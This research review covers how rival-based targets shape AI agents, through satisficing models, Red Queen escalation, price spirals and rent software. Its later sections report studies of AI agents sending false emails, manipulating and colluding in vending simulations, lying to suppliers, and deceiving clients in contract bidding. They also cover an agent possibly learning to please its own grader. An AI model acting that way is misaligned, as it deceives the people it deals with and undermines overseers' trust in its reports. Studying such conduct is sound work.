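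In the long run, the agents' tolerance for poor results mattered more than how high they aimed. Populations that refused only the very worst results all found the best strategy, as long as they aimed for at least roughly the 40th percentile, though they took longer. Populations that aimed only for the top and would not accept poor results along the way did worst. A rising target therefore made satisficers act something like maximizers only if they could accept worse results for a while. An operator that compares its agent with rivals every month and never accepts a bad month may well be preventing this.

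Two variations in the paper's appendix are consistent with Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. When trapped agents moved at random instead of staying put, all of them eventually reached the best results, much as occasional pushes free an agent from a poor option. When agents' reference points also included their own past results, every type of agent did better than with peer comparison alone. In a version with competition, where weak agents dropped out of the market, agents with the moderate targets of the main example survived best.

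Comparison doesn't necessarily push everyone towards the best option, either. *Regulating Organizational Search*, a computational model of units within a single organisation, finds that comparing units with each other guarantees that some keep exploring while others stick with what they have. Comparison also protects units from abandoning a good option too early. If each unit's target is the average performance of its peers, some units will usually be above their target and have no reason to search.

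### High targets and narrow search

These models assume that an agent below its target looks for something better. Experiments with people suggest that a high target can have the opposite effect. In *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, participants played a research manager who chose one of three product platforms in each of 50 rounds. The platforms paid an average of 25, 20 and 15, and each payment could be up to 10 higher or lower. Participants read that the previous manager had earned a total of either 1,250 or 1,000, and were asked to beat that figure. Like a rival-set target, this one came from someone else's result, but it stayed the same throughout.

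Participants with the high target chose the best platform in 29.1 rounds on average, compared with 26.3 for those with the moderate target. They chose the worst one in 7.9 rounds, compared with 9.9. The proposed explanation is that people treat a payment above the target as a success and one below it as a failure. With a target of 25 per round, the worst platform fails almost every time, so people soon learn to avoid it. With a target of 20, it succeeds about 30% of the time, which makes it harder to tell from the others.

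The higher target moved people towards the best option, which supports the argument so far, but the effect was modest. Choosing at random would have earned about 1,000 and always choosing the best platform about 1,250. The high-target group earned 1,109, closing about 43% of that gap, and the moderate group earned 1,083, closing about 33%.

When the platforms changed, however, a high target delayed the discovery of a better option. In another experiment, the worst platform became the best after round 30, and the other two got worse. In the remaining 20 rounds, the high-target group chose the new best platform 5.0 times on average, compared with 7.5 for the moderate group, and earned slightly less. When there were 50 rounds after the change instead of 20, the high-target group eventually overtook the others, choosing the new best platform 13.8 times in rounds 61 to 80, against 10.1 for the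 moderate group.

In a further experiment, the worst platform's average rose from 15 to 30 while the two better platforms stayed the same. Participants with the high target chose the improved platform in only 3.3 of the last 20 rounds. Their usual platform still averaged 25, equal to their target, so they had little reason to keep checking the others, as a maximizer would have needed to do. If a rival manager had found the improved platform and the participants' target had risen to 30, their usual platform would no longer have met it. The experiments did not test this, because the target never changed, and according to the paper, its findings may not hold when a target is higher than any available option can reach.

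*How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?* reports the same pattern in laboratory experiments and contrasts it with earlier findings that challenging goals hurt performance in search tasks. The effect of a high target may therefore depend on whether the agent is learning which of a few known options is best or looking for new ones. All the participants were people, and an AI agent may not sort its results into successes and failures in the same way. An agent with a pass/fail score does so by design, though, and would be a natural place to look for the same effect.

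### Who is doing the maximizing?

Another objection is that the operator is the maximizer and the agent is only its instrument, because the agent's code never changes. If the operator lowered the target back to 60, the agent would go back to accepting five campaigns.

The objection is right about the agent's code. Testing the agent at a target of 60 would accurately show that it is a mild satisficer at that target, but the test would be a poor guide to what the agent does after its target has risen for a year. To predict the agent's behavior, we need to know both how the operator sets targets and how the agent chooses.

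But the operator need not be a maximizer either. An operator that only wants to keep up with the best rival would stop raising the target if the rival stopped improving. The simulations by Zeijen and colleagues contain no operator at all. Each agent is satisfied with a place in the top 25%, yet the level that satisfies it climbs almost to the best possible result. In both cases, the target rises because "good enough" is defined by comparison with others who are also improving.

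If the agent foresees the rises, its own planning can also lead it to do more than its current target requires. For example, it might run its best campaign in the first month to prepare for the tenth, even though its current target is still 60. Lowering this month's target would not stop it from saving for later months. The operator would have to change what the agent expects of future targets, or give it a task that ends with the month.

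## Red Queen dynamics between agents with linked targets

So far, rivals have improved independently of the agent, but a rival's operator may use the same kind of target rule. If firm A bases its agent's target on firm B's results, and firm B does the same with firm A's, each agent's success raises the other's target. This is a Red Queen dynamic, in which each competitor must keep improving to keep its relative place because the others improve too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

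### From extinct species to competing banks

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973, in a paper called *A New Evolutionary Law*. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen’s Red Queen Hypothesis*, recounts that several leading journals rejected it, so Van Valen started a journal of his own and made it the first article. For many groups of organisms, from single-celled foraminifera to mammals, Van Valen plotted how many members survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale, most of the plots were close to straight lines. A straight line means that the group loses the same share of its members in every period:

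N(t) = N₀ × e^(−δt)

Here N₀ is the starting number and δ is the extinction rate. If δ is 0.1 per million years, half the members disappear in about 7 million years. Because δ is constant, a species that has already lasted 50 million years is just as likely to go extinct as a new one.

This is odd if evolution improves species, since older species should then be less likely to die out. Van Valen's answer was that the other species improve as well (Occam's Typewriter, *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, 2010). One species' success comes at the expense of others that live in a similar way, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel out, so species can get better in absolute terms without becoming any safer. Van Valen stressed that this needs no change in the climate or landscape, because species keep changing one another's surroundings.

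Biologists still dispute whether extinction rates are constant. Nautilus reports that researchers at the University of Zurich refuted the idea for sharks and rays, using 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years. Even a constant rate would not prove that competition causes extinctions. A rival theory, the Court Jester, attributes most extinctions to unpredictable changes in the physical environment. Solé suggests that competition between species may dominate over short periods and outside causes over long ones.

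William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the idea to companies in 1996. They argued that a firm under competitive pressure looks for ways to do better and becomes a stronger competitor as it learns. This puts pressure on its rivals, which learn in turn and put pressure back on the first firm. They tested this on the failure rates of banks in Illinois. Banks that had recently faced competition were less likely to fail, as the theory predicts. Competition in the distant past made failure more likely, apparently because banks kept relying on lessons that no longer applied. Facing many different generations of rivals also made failure more likely.

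These findings fit the idea that firms improve in response to each other, but the evidence is indirect because failure records show which banks survived and don't record what managers aimed for. It is also hard to rule out that some survivors were strong from the start.

Barnett and Hansen's Red Queen process can occur even when rivals don't affect an agent's target. Suppose an agent has a fixed target of 60 and five of its ten sales campaigns meet it. A rival then wins over some of its customers, so every campaign earns 10 less. Only four campaigns now earn 60 or more, just as if the operator had raised the target to 70. A rival can therefore put pressure on a satisficer by lowering the satisficer's results or by raising its target, and fixing the target prevents only the latter.

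### Rivals who improve anyway and rivals who respond

Some rivals would improve even if the agent did not exist, for example by switching to a better AI model. Others improve because their operators saw the agent's improved results and asked for more.

Whether one operator can stop the escalation alone depends on why its rival's agent is improving. If operator B's agent gains 2 points a month whatever happens, operator A can freeze its own agent's target, but B's results will keep rising and A will fall behind. If B's agent improves only because A's agent did, A can stop the escalation by freezing its agent's target, because B then has nothing new to respond to.

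The two kinds of rival are hard to tell apart by their results, which rise in both cases. An operator would have to see what a rival does after the operator's own results stall. Many rivals are probably a mixture.

### Two operators who watch each other

A simple model shows when mutual comparison gets out of hand. Each round, A's operator sets its agent's target at k(A) times B's last result, and B's operator sets its target at k(B) times A's last result. Suppose for now that both agents always hit their targets exactly. After two rounds, A's result depends on its own earlier result:

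A(t+2) = k(A) × B(t+1) = k(A) × k(B) × A(t)

So every two rounds, the level is multiplied by the product of the two k's. The table shows the results after ten rounds when both agents start at 60, with and without a one-way rule.

| k(A) | k(B) | Product | Results of A and B after ten rounds | With a one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.1025 | 97.7 and 97.7 | 97.7 and 97.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 88.2 and 88.2 | 98.0 and 88.2 |
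| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 48.9 and 48.9 | 72 and 60 |

If the product of the two multipliers is above 1, the level grows without limit. In the second row, B's operator asks for only 90% of A's result, but the level still grows because A's operator asks for 120% of B's, which makes the product 1.08. If the product is below 1, the level shrinks. Under a one-way rule that stops targets from falling, they instead stay constant after at most one more rise.

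Reporting delays slow the rise in targets when rivals respond to each other, because each round takes longer, but not when a rival would improve anyway. If two operators each ask their agent for 5% more than the other's latest monthly figure, the targets rise by 5% a month. If the figures are three months old, the targets rise by 5% a quarter.

Real agents cannot always hit their targets, and the targets can grow without limit only if the results can. If both agents have the ten campaigns, neither can earn more than 100, so two operators with multipliers of 1.05 end up setting a target of 105 every month that neither agent reaches.

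Agents that follow the stop rule also tend to overshoot, which makes the climb easier to start. Suppose both operators ask for only 90% of the other's last result, so the product of the two ratios is 0.81. If the agents hit their targets exactly, their results would drift down together. But an agent with the stop rule and a target of 60 may happen to find the campaign that earns 90. The other operator then asks for 81, which only the campaigns that earn 90 and 100 can meet. The targets can no longer fall below 81, because every acceptable campaign earns at least 90, and 90% of 90 is 81. Both agents eventually reach this point, with two acceptable campaigns left out of ten, although neither operator asked its agent to match its rival.

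An operator can also add a fixed amount to the target. Suppose both operators set the target at 20 plus 0.8 times the rival's last result. Starting from 60, the targets are 68, 74.4, 79.5 and 83.6, and they approach 100, the value the rule leaves unchanged (20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100). Starting from 150, they fall towards 100. In both cases, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

This rule prevents the runaway growth, but the targets can still be demanding. A target of 100 leaves only the best campaign. With a fixed part of 12, the targets would settle at 60 and leave five campaigns. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the size of the fixed part, which somebody has to choose.

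### The $23 million biology book

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers accidentally ran something very close to this model. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a second copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, found two new copies on sale, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91. The book was out of print, but used copies cost as little as $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how he worked out the pattern by watching the page.

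Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen saw that the prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. The product is about 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days.

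Eisen's figures are consistent with one another. He recorded an early bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57. Multiplying this eight times by the product of the two multipliers gives a figure within $100 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which he dates to 18 April. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the spiral began from prices like these, it must have run for about seven weeks before anyone corrected it. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) gives the same peak price but credits the discovery to Eisen, so it isn't independent confirmation.

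Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. He thought profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy. It had many good customer ratings, so it could list the book at a higher price and buy profnath's copy if somebody ordered. On this reading, both rules were sensible on their own, profnath's was even a rule for undercutting, and neither seller wanted a price of $23 million.

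The case is good evidence that linked rules can escalate out of control without anyone intending it, but linked targets differ in an important way. A seller can list a book at any price, and the listing stays up even if nobody buys. An agent that has to *earn* its target reaches the limits of its options long before 23 million. The nearest equivalent would be an operator that keeps raising a target without checking whether its agent can reach it. Eisen noted that neither seller's program had a sanity check on its prices.

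### Copying the winner or keeping up with the average

Profits behave differently from prices because one firm's decisions affect what another can earn. Two economic models of firms that look at each other's profits lead to opposite conclusions.

Fernando Vega-Redondo's model (1997) has several firms with identical costs that sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Every firm sees what the others produced and earned. When a firm revises its output, it usually copies the firm that earned the most, but occasionally it tries another output at random. Vega-Redondo proved that as these experiments become rare, the firms spend nearly all their time at the competitive output, where the price just covers the cost of one more unit.

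Suppose two firms each make a product for 10 per unit, and the price is 130 minus their total output. If each makes 30 units, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800, which gives them the highest possible combined profit. If one firm then tries a larger output and earns more, the other copies it, and the process repeats.

| Both firms make | Profit of each | One firm tries | Its profit | The other's profit |
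|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60 | 600 | 500 |
| 60 | 0 | 70 | −700 | −600 |

In the second row, the firm that expands sees its profit fall from 1,600 to 1,500. Its rival's profit falls further, to 1,200, so the rival copies the larger output. If the firms keep expanding and copying whichever of them earns more, both end up producing 60 and earning nothing, though customers benefit. A firm that then tries 70 does worse than its rival, and one that tries 50 earns 500 while its rival earns 600, so the rival copies neither change.

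The model in Huw Dixon's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000) is much closer to satisficing. It has many separate markets with two firms in each, and every firm's target is the average profit across the whole economy. A firm that earns at least the average keeps its current output, and one that earns less tries another, with some chance of trying every possible output. Over time, the firms in every market end up colluding, in the sense that each pair earns the highest joint profit available, even though they never communicate.

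In the same example, no pair can earn more than 3,600 together, so the average profit per firm can never exceed 1,800. A pair that makes 30 units each therefore always meets its target and never changes. Suppose one such pair exists but another pair does not yet make 30 each. Profits must then differ across firms, since they could be equal only if every firm earned 1,800. So at least one firm earns less than the average and keeps experimenting, and the process can stop only when every pair makes 30 each.

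Dixon's satisficing firms earn more than maximizers would because their target is a rising average that only full cooperation can meet. If two firms each chose their most profitable output given what the other makes, they would make 40 units each and earn 1,600 each.

Whether firms compete or collude may depend on whom they compare themselves with, not just on whether they copy the best or follow the average. Vega-Redondo's firms compare themselves with a competitor in the same market, whose profits they can reduce, while Dixon's compare themselves mostly with firms in other markets, whose profits they cannot affect. If only one market existed, the average rule would not produce collusion, since two firms making 60 units each and earning nothing would both be at the average and see no reason to change. For an operator that sets a target from rivals' results, it therefore matters a lot whether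 its own agent can lower those results.

Both models also assume that firms see each other's profits accurately and that conditions stay the same while firms experiment, which is rarely true. They give little insight into how agents built on language models set prices, which experiments would need to test.

### Rent software and a market of its own users

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its marketing promised that they could outperform the market, which consists partly of other RealPage users. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, and they later added several large landlords to the suit. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them, so that they moved their rents together instead of competing. Renters had already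 brought class actions after the news organisation ProPublica reported on the software in 2022.

RealPage denied wrongdoing. It argued that landlords set their own rents and are free to reject its recommendations, and that the software also recommends lowering rents when demand is weak. On this account, the program helps each landlord understand the market but does not coordinate them.

In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to a court-appointed monitor and to limits on its use of competitors' private data, including a rule that the data must be at least a year old before being used to train the software's models. Many landlords also agreed to settle with the renters. None of these agreements decided whether the software had raised rents unlawfully.

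The two-operator model shows why the number of users matters. Suppose every landlord who uses a pricing program charges 3% more than last month's average rent, and the others leave their rents alone. If half of all landlords use it, the average rent settles about 3% higher, and the users charge about 6% more than before. If 80% use it, the average settles about 14% higher, and the users charge about 17% more. If everyone uses it, rents rise by 3% every month until tenants refuse to pay. Landlords cannot all charge more than the average, and each attempt to do so raises the average that the others are trying to beat.

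Unlike the rule in this example, RealPage's software forecast demand and took vacancies into account, and the courts have not established how much it affected rents. The example only shows that a rule that is harmless when one firm uses it can raise rents across the market when most firms do. The settlement's limit on using recent data would slow such a loop, since older figures make each round longer. It would do little about rent increases with other causes.

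### Programs evolved against each other

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Red Queen dynamic in a fully controlled experiment using Core War. In this 1984 programming game, small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. An evolutionary algorithm kept the warriors that survived longest and eliminated the most opponents.

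The researchers first evolved a new warrior against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could defeat or tie 96.3% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9%. Each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it was trained on.

The researchers then ran the process in rounds, where each new warrior had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They did 96 separate runs, each starting from a different human warrior. They tested the winners against 317 human warriors not used in training, and the share that a winner could defeat or tie rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior, which they chose as an example, defeated about 80% of the human ones.

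Warriors from separate runs also began to get similar results against the same opponents, although their code stayed just as varied. This resembles the claim that rising targets lead different agents to the same behaviour. But the effect was weak. It appeared only in statistics across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The researchers also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When each new warrior trained against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. An operator that always compares its agent with this month's leader could run into the same problem, with the agent repeatedly changing its strategy without getting better overall. Comparing the agent with a longer list of past rivals gives some protection.

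The experiment provides limited evidence about satisficers because its algorithm searched for the best warrior in every round, which made it a maximizer throughout, and because the earlier warriors never changed. Each winner shaped its successors but never had to respond to them. As the list of old opponents grew, each new one also changed the test less.

### Raising the standard on purpose

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves AI agents by editing their code and keeping the versions that score well. For some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, no automatic test can supply the score, so another AI program, the evaluator, grades the work. The system improves the evaluators too, so the standard the agents must meet changes by design.

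The standard changes only between stages. During each stage, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while the system develops possible replacements and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on those examples than the old one. If it does, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

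The two Amazon sellers got into trouble because each one's price depended only on the other's, and no outside figure could pull it back. Here, an agent's success alone cannot raise the standard, because a new evaluator must do well on examples that the agents cannot change. If the system tests candidates on all the examples, each new evaluator scores higher on them than the one it replaces. If it has to estimate the scores, and each estimate is off by at most η, the standard can slip by at most 2η at each replacement.

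On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, an agent developed this way solved 82.1% of tasks held out from development, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluation. The evaluator was an extra code reviewer used alongside the benchmark's own tests. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the system's best writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluation writer. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, so this comparison partly tests whether the writer had learned to score well with its own grader. In proof writing, both approaches averaged 3.73 out of 7 at equal cost, and the new system pulled ahead only after a much longer search.

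One part of the design resembles a target ratchet. After replacing a paper reviewer, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. Iacob and colleagues did this because the reviewer from the fixed-evaluation system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer treated the two about equally, but it was also harsher overall, accepting about 32% of papers in a set where the true acceptance rate was 50%, and less accurate than the lenient reviewer. The fixed examples kept its accuracy at around 80%, which is probably why it didn't become even harsher.

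## What agents do when a rival's level is out of reach

Operators who keep raising their agents' targets in response to each other eventually set them higher than either agent can reach. A target can also be out of reach because the rival has better options. The agent may then do its best and fall short, gamble on a long shot, or make its result look better than it is.

### A safe plan and a gamble

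Suppose the target is 100 because the best rival earned 100 last month, and the agent has two plans. The safe plan earns 90 for certain. The risky plan earns 120 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its expected earnings are 0.3 × 120 = 36. A maximizer takes the safe plan, because 90 is more than 36. An agent scored pass/fail on the target takes the risky plan, because that plan has a 30% chance of reaching 100 and the safe plan has none.

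The table adds other kinds of agent and two other targets. The agent in the last row tries to minimize its expected shortfall below the target.

| Agent | Target 80 | Target 100 | Target 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Pass/fail score | Safe | Risky | No preference |
| Stop rule | Safe | Neither plan qualifies | Neither plan qualifies |
| Exact target | Safe 81% of the time, otherwise risky | Cannot average 100 | Cannot average 130 |
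| Smallest shortfall | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The pass/fail agent switches plans when the target rises from 90 to 91, so a one-point improvement by the rival lowers the expected earnings of the agent's operator by 54. With a target of 60, the agent would have taken the safe plan.

The agent gambles because it scores 90 and 0 as equal failures, so risking the 90 can't lower its score. The shortfall agent expects to miss by 10 with the safe plan and by 70 with the risky one, so it chooses the safe plan. An operator could also score the agent on its earnings plus a bonus B for reaching the target. The risky plan would then be worth 36 + 0.3B and the safe plan 90, so the agent would gamble only if the bonus were above 180.

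When no plan qualifies, an agent with the stop rule becomes a maximizer if its designer has told it to fall back on the plan with the highest expected earnings. An agent using Gilboa and Schmeidler's scoring rule would choose almost at random if its target stayed far too high.

A gamble can also mislead a rival's operator. Under a one-way rule the target of 100 never falls, so the pass/fail agent gambles every month. Over a year it can expect to earn 432, which is 40% of the 1,080 it could earn, but it has a 99% chance of earning 120 in at least one month. If a rival's operator sets a one-way target equal to this agent's latest result, that target will almost certainly reach 120 within the year, and the rival will then have to match a lucky month.

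James March and Zur Shapira argued in 1987 that managers also take more risks when their results are below target. In 1992 they added a second reference point, the level at which a person or firm could not survive. People who focus on a missed target take more risks, but people who focus on survival become more cautious as the danger gets closer. A pass/fail score includes only the target, so an agent that would be shut down after earning nothing has no reason to avoid the risky plan unless its designer gives survival some weight.

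### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a rival can pull ahead. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it.

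Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that also always chooses Safe ties and earns 9 + 50 = 59. If it chooses Unsafe just once, it finishes half a step ahead and expects about 99, given a 10% risk of a setback. If it chooses Unsafe every time, it expects only about 12. The company does best by staying barely ahead of the rival, much like an agent whose target is to finish first.

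Before collecting data, the researchers had registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and a separate test of their attitude to gambles did not predict how they played. In a third treatment, which the researchers added later with a maximum of 10%, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One figure caption has this the wrong way round, but the regression results agree on the direction.)

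In 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest other pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the main regressions, the odds were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the model included. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimates may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

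The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest regression that includes race position, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. In the fullest regression, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only after a round in which both companies had chosen Safe. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the same regression implies that each step ahead raised the odds by about 19%. When the regression omits the participant's first-round choice, the 26% reduction shrinks to 21% and is no longer statistically significant.

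Choosing Unsafe also makes sense for a company too far behind to win or tie, because it then faces no setback and earns more in every round. A company that only maximized its payoff would do the same, so this pattern doesn't require a fear of losing.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that they kept competition constant. Everyone had one rival and a prize for finishing first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a rival-set target from that of competition in general. It would be useful to compare this with a version in which each person raced alone to a finishing line, with the same prize for reaching it. If people who were behind schedule chose Unsafe as often as people who were behind a rival, being behind would matter more than having a rival.

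### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* and extended it to as many as five companies. Before interpreting any choices, they tested whether the models understood the game with 41 questions about its rules, payoffs, current state and final scores. Models that recalled the rules well could still be bad at tracking the state of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic or relabelling the two actions could change their later choices, although the rules stayed the same.

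Agents are harder to compare with people when they misjudge how far behind they are, because they will not respond consistently to a rival's level and their gambles may be miscalculations. An operator can remove some of this difficulty by computing the target and giving it to the agent as a number, so the agent doesn't have to work out its rival's position.

The seven model versions in the study had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices reacted differently to the opponent's last move and to their position in the race. Adding companies did not push all the models in the same direction either. The researchers describe these results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

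Comparing races of different sizes wouldn't isolate the effect of rivals anyway, because the payoffs change too. With N companies, of which k choose Safe in a given round, the payoffs are:

Safe: 4 / (k + 1.5 × (N − k)) − 1

Unsafe: 1.5 × 4 / (k + 1.5 × (N − k))

When two companies both choose Safe, each earns 1 per round. When five companies all choose Safe, each loses 0.2, although each would earn 0.8 if all five chose Unsafe. A model that chose Unsafe more often in the five-company race might be reacting to the poor return on Safe development rather than to the number of competitors.

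### Vending machines and false emails

The race offers only two actions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a setting with more options called Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents, usually four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and drops out after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. The agents serve the same customers, see one another's prices and stock, and can exchange emails, money and products.

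Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails that agents based on 13 models sent each other in 20 of these simulations. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to fix prices or otherwise restrict competition, whether or not the sender acted on it. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. They found that 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, with some in every simulation. When two other language models classified the emails instead, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%.

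About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. The researchers had a summary of the agent's reasoning for 131 of them, and none confirmed an intention to mislead. But a summary can omit that intention, and the reasoning behind another 69 emails that looked harmless showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. Excluding all the emails with false claims reduced the rate of misaligned emails to 4.4%. The rate could also be too low, because each of the three judges caught only 57% of the misaligned emails in a sample of 50 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, though that figure is very rough because it appears to rest on seven emails.

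Li and colleagues also found that the odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had sent the agent a misaligned email among their previous five. Applied to a starting probability of 12.6%, this would raise it to about 19%. The result held in all their checks, including one that compared each agent only with itself, where the odds ratio was 1.42. Similarly, in the race experiment, an opponent's Unsafe choice was the clearest predictor of a participant's own.

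Low stock had a similar but less reliable association. When an agent's inventory was in the lowest quarter for that simulation, the odds were 1.58 times as high. The ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the two replacement judges, and neither was statistically significant. Agents with little stock depend on others to sell them more, so they may have more to gain from manipulation. In an exploratory breakdown, the association was strong for manipulation and absent for false claims, which fits this explanation.

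Falling revenue is the closest of these conditions to missing a target, and it had no detectable effect. The odds ratio was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.28 to 2.45), but the measure was available for only 196 emails, so the data can't rule out that falling revenue more than doubles the odds of misconduct or cuts them by two-thirds. The measure also compares the agent's revenue over three days with its own recent past, not with a rival's performance. Testing the effect of a rival-set target would require the gap between the agent's balance and its best competitor's.

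The misconduct also became less common over the year, with the odds falling by about 10% every 30 simulated days. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that agents may test each other early on and then settle into a routine, but they can't confirm this from their data.

### What the vending agents had to achieve

An instruction to beat the other agents would set a target that depends on rivals, so the exact wording matters. Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon Labs, write that the agents were instructed to run their businesses profitably. They searched copies of 58 requests sent to the models, 52 of which a program could read, and found no instruction about deception or collusion in those 52. Each agent's score was its own total profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) similarly describes the way to win as to "maximize money balance over time".

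TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the mission differently, as making more money than the other models. An agent with that goal could stop once it had a comfortable lead, whereas an agent that maximizes its balance would keep trying to earn more. The article covers later simulations, for which Andon Labs may have changed the instructions. The agents in the email study, however, were maximizers that happened to have competitors. They had no target to fall short of, so their misconduct isn't evidence of what a satisficer does when its rival's level is out of reach.

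Twelve of the study's models had also taken the original test, in which one agent runs a business alone. They earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. Nine earned less with competitors, three earned slightly more, and the largest declines were among the most capable models. This comparison of profits doesn't measure how competition affects the same kind of misconduct, because an agent working alone has no competitors to email. Sharing customers could lower profits even if every agent were honest. An operator who based a target on solo results would set it at more than twice what the average model earned against rivals.

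TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, set a record average balance of $11,182 in competitive operation, but also that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena. The record may well be a solo score, because the headline score on the current solo benchmark is an average of five simulated years per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Until that is clear, the $11,182 shouldn't be compared with the Arena results.

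According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying customers $655 in refunds over six Arena simulations, while Opus 5 paid only $8.54. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, so winning didn't require the worst conduct. A maximizer that ignored all ethical limits would pay refunds only if they earned more than they cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's win suggests that refunds either paid for themselves or cost too little to change the result.

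Models also behave very differently under the same rules. In the email study, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% between models and was unrelated to how much each model earned running a business alone. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 4.8, took part in fewer price cartels but earned less. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Lying to a supplier doesn't require a competing agent, so the pursuit of profit may be enough to explain it.

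### When only a false claim can win

An agent is most tempted to make false claims when it can't win honestly. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid on 50 simulated contracts. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client chose between the agents based on their claims. The agents' only goal was to win the contract.

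When each agent submitted a single bid without explicit permission to deceive, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model, yet the agents won only 2% to 10% of the contracts. The researchers then let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions. With deception explicitly allowed, this revision raised the share of contracts won by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and the model made more false claims. Ying and colleagues also report that agents drifted towards deception when nobody steered their revisions, and that honest strategies often failed when the agents moved on to other tasks.

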